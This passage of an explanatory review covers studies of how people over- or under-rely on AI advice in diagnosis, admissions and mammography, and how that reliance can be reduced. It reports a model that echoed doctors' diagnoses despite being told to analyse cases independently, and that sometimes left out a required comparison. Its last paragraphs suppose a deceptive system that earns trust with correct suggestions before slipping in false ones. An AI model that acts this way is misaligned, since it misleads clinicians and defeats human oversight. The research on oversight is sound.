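| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and that gain could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible. But most of the harm remained even though the explanation pointed to the fault. A mark on an image shows which area the model used, and the clinician has to work out what the model detected there and whether it matters.

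The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reports a similar result. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction raised their accuracy only to 88.5%.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If people skip checks because trusting is easier, a designer can make it harder to trust without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time.

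Some people saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others had to ask for it, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first, three designs the researchers call *cognitive forcing*. Cognitive forcing lowered overreliance in choosing the ingredient from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with cognitive forcing, and 49% with no AI.

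The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, and whenever the AI was wrong, the main source of carbohydrate was missing from the list. Anyone could have caught the error by comparing the list with the picture. But when the advice came immediately, people accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. This result also counts against the idea that people will use a check just because it is available.

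Cognitive forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% compared with 56%. Because accuracy rose when the advice was wrong, it must have fallen when the advice was right, from about 72% to 67% by subtraction. The overreliance figure also combines all three designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of answering first.

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), Ma and colleagues asked people for a more detailed commitment. Their 153 participants predicted whether a university had admitted each of four applicants. People in the deliberation group first stated how much each part of the application counted for or against admission. They then saw the AI's figures and discussed the differences with it through GPT-3.5.

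The AI could change its mind by a fixed formula. Write *A* for its figure, *P* for the person's, *U* for its own uncertainty and *S* for the strength of the person's argument, with *U* and *S* between 0 and 1. Its new figure was

((1 − *U*) × *A* + *S* × *P*) / (1 − *U* + *S*)

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the person estimates that they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.8, the AI changes its estimate to 4 points, halfway between the two. If *S* is only 0.4, it changes its estimate to 7. The language model rated the strength of each argument for qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence, so a wrong but well-expressed argument could change the AI's estimate more than a correct but clumsy one.

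The deliberation group was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a group that saw ordinary explanations. Overreliance was 47% in the deliberation group and 65% in the explanation group. Deliberation took a median of 236 seconds per decision, seven times as long as reading the explanations.

Each person judged four applicants, so the gain amounts to about 0.3 of a correct answer per person. The deliberation group did not do significantly better than people who worked alone. The AI was wrong about two of the four applicants, so any design that made people distrust it would have reduced overreliance with little downside. People in the deliberation group mostly kept their own opinions. The researchers accept that deliberation might not help when the AI is accurate.

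The explanation group had also given its own prediction before seeing the AI's, yet it accepted 65% of the wrong recommendations. People evidently give up a prediction easily when they haven't stated reasons for it. Those who deliberated stated reasons for each part, which may have made them defend their view or shown them exactly where the AI disagreed. Fifteen of these 48 people noticed that the AI favoured American applicants over Asian ones. Finding such a bias is useful for auditing a system even when it doesn't resolve an individual applicant's case.

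### Doctor and model each give an opinion

These studies used simulated systems or models that are now old, and most of the participants were not experts. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 US doctors in the winter of 2024–25. They gave GPT-4 written instructions to work as a partner. The doctor and the model each assessed a case, and the model then listed which diagnoses came from the doctor, the model or both, and briefly critiqued each one. The doctor could question the model before giving a final answer.

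Twenty-seven doctors saw the model's assessment before writing their own, while 43 in a second group wrote theirs first. Both groups had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Two doctors graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps, without knowing who had written each answer.

| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 75% |
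| Doctors after the model's second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

The top row shows the first answers of the 43 doctors who answered before seeing the model's opinion. The same doctors scored about seven points higher after seeing it, but looking at the case a second time could explain part of that gain. The overall difference between doctors who saw the model's opinion first and those who answered first could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9% higher (*p* = 0.026).

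A doctor who copied the model's answers would have scored about as well as either group, so these averages can't show whether doctors checked what they read. The second opinion raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Yet at least 96% of doctors in each group said the model's recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses.

In at least one exchange in the transcripts, a doctor checked the model's claim against the case description. The model had written that the patient had a fever, and the doctor replied that the description did not report one. The temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the model then withdrew the claim. The claim was small and the doctor had the evidence at hand, as in the situation Fok and Weld describe.

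An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues used the same cases and found that an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve doctors' scores, although the model alone did very well. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference in results to their design. That may be right, but more of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI (32%, compared with 8% in the later one). The later trial also had no group with an ordinary chatbot, and the group that scored highest could skip the comparison of the two opinions.

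### The model copied the doctors

Doctors who answer before seeing the model's answer can't simply copy it, but Everett and colleagues found that the model can then copy the doctors. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers.

In a sample of 29 cases where the model had seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its supposedly independent list included all three 48% of the time. When the model had not seen a doctor's diagnoses for a case, its list included all three only 3% of the time. Agreement between the model and the doctor was therefore poor evidence that either was right, and a doctor who had missed the true diagnosis was less likely to learn it from the model.

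The system can fix this by giving the model the case without the doctor's answers, storing its assessment, and revealing each opinion only after both have been recorded. Ordinary software should enforce this order, because written instructions did not. In about 10% of cases where the doctor wrote first, the model also left out the comparison it was supposed to display.

Timing may matter as well as order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested AI advice given during a consultation rather than after it. Doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 78 of 120 simulated consultations without the AI (65%) and 105 of 140 with it (75%). After statistical adjustment, this is about one more correct list for every eight consultations, though the true rate could be anywhere from one in four to one in 37. As in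 the trial by Everett and colleagues, the average doesn't show how doctors responded to wrong advice.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring about copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors were evidently not pasting in the chatbot's text, but the notes would also have been similar if they had ignored it, and the comparison does not show whether anyone caught a mistake.

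### Too much trust and too little

The most alarming figures on wrong advice come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

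| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by more than a third. The review treats the figures as a response to supposed AI advice because no real system was involved. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that found the same tendency in doctors who used a language model.

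*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure, but showing them its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and did harm when it was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposes having the AI read the cases it is confident about and showing its advice on the remaining cases only to clinicians who are unsure.

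These findings conflict less than they seem to. A person who can't tell good advice from bad may follow some of the bad and reject some of the good, and how often they do each will depend on how much they trust the machine in general. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Changing people's general level of trust only trades one kind of mistake for the other. Cognitive forcing seems to have had this effect in the meal experiment, where it made people less accurate when the advice was right.

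Measures of overreliance can also mislead. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a machine that is right 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person should follow the machine, but the usual measure would count this as overreliance whenever the machine was wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person followed whichever party was more likely to be right, given what the person knew at the time. By that standard, some of the people who accepted wrong advice in these experiments acted reasonably. But when a person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, reasonable reliance can still let those mistakes through.

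### Rare errors and deliberate ones

The researchers who controlled the advice made it wrong often enough to measure how people responded to errors. It was wrong 20% of the time in the mazes, 25% for the meals, 30% for the later mammograms and 50% for the university applicants. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases, it takes about 10,000 decisions to observe 100 responses to an error. The trial by Everett and colleagues analysed 254 cases, which would contain two or three errors at that rate.

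People might behave differently when errors are rare. Lin and colleagues argue that a reliable system gives its users few chances to practise correcting it, and that fluent answers lead people to stop checking once something sounds right. If they are right, oversight will fail suddenly, when an unusual case requires the understanding that people have lost. An hour-long experiment is too short to test this, but a hospital could follow the same doctors for months and include occasional cases in which it knows the advice is wrong.

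The trials are also limited to cases with known answers. Researchers can count how often people accept a machine's mistakes only when the correct diagnosis is already settled, and people may find it harder to check a machine on unsettled questions. Without an agreed answer, even careful follow-up may not reveal whether the person or the machine was wrong.

Except in the training experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the mistakes in these studies did not come from a system that was trying to get them accepted. In that experiment, people became worse at judging the system's solutions as it learned. The mammography study shows that a system might need little cunning to mislead people. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones, and no argument designed to persuade them. A deceptive system could build up a much longer record of correct suggestions and make false claims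 only in cases that a doctor can't easily check.
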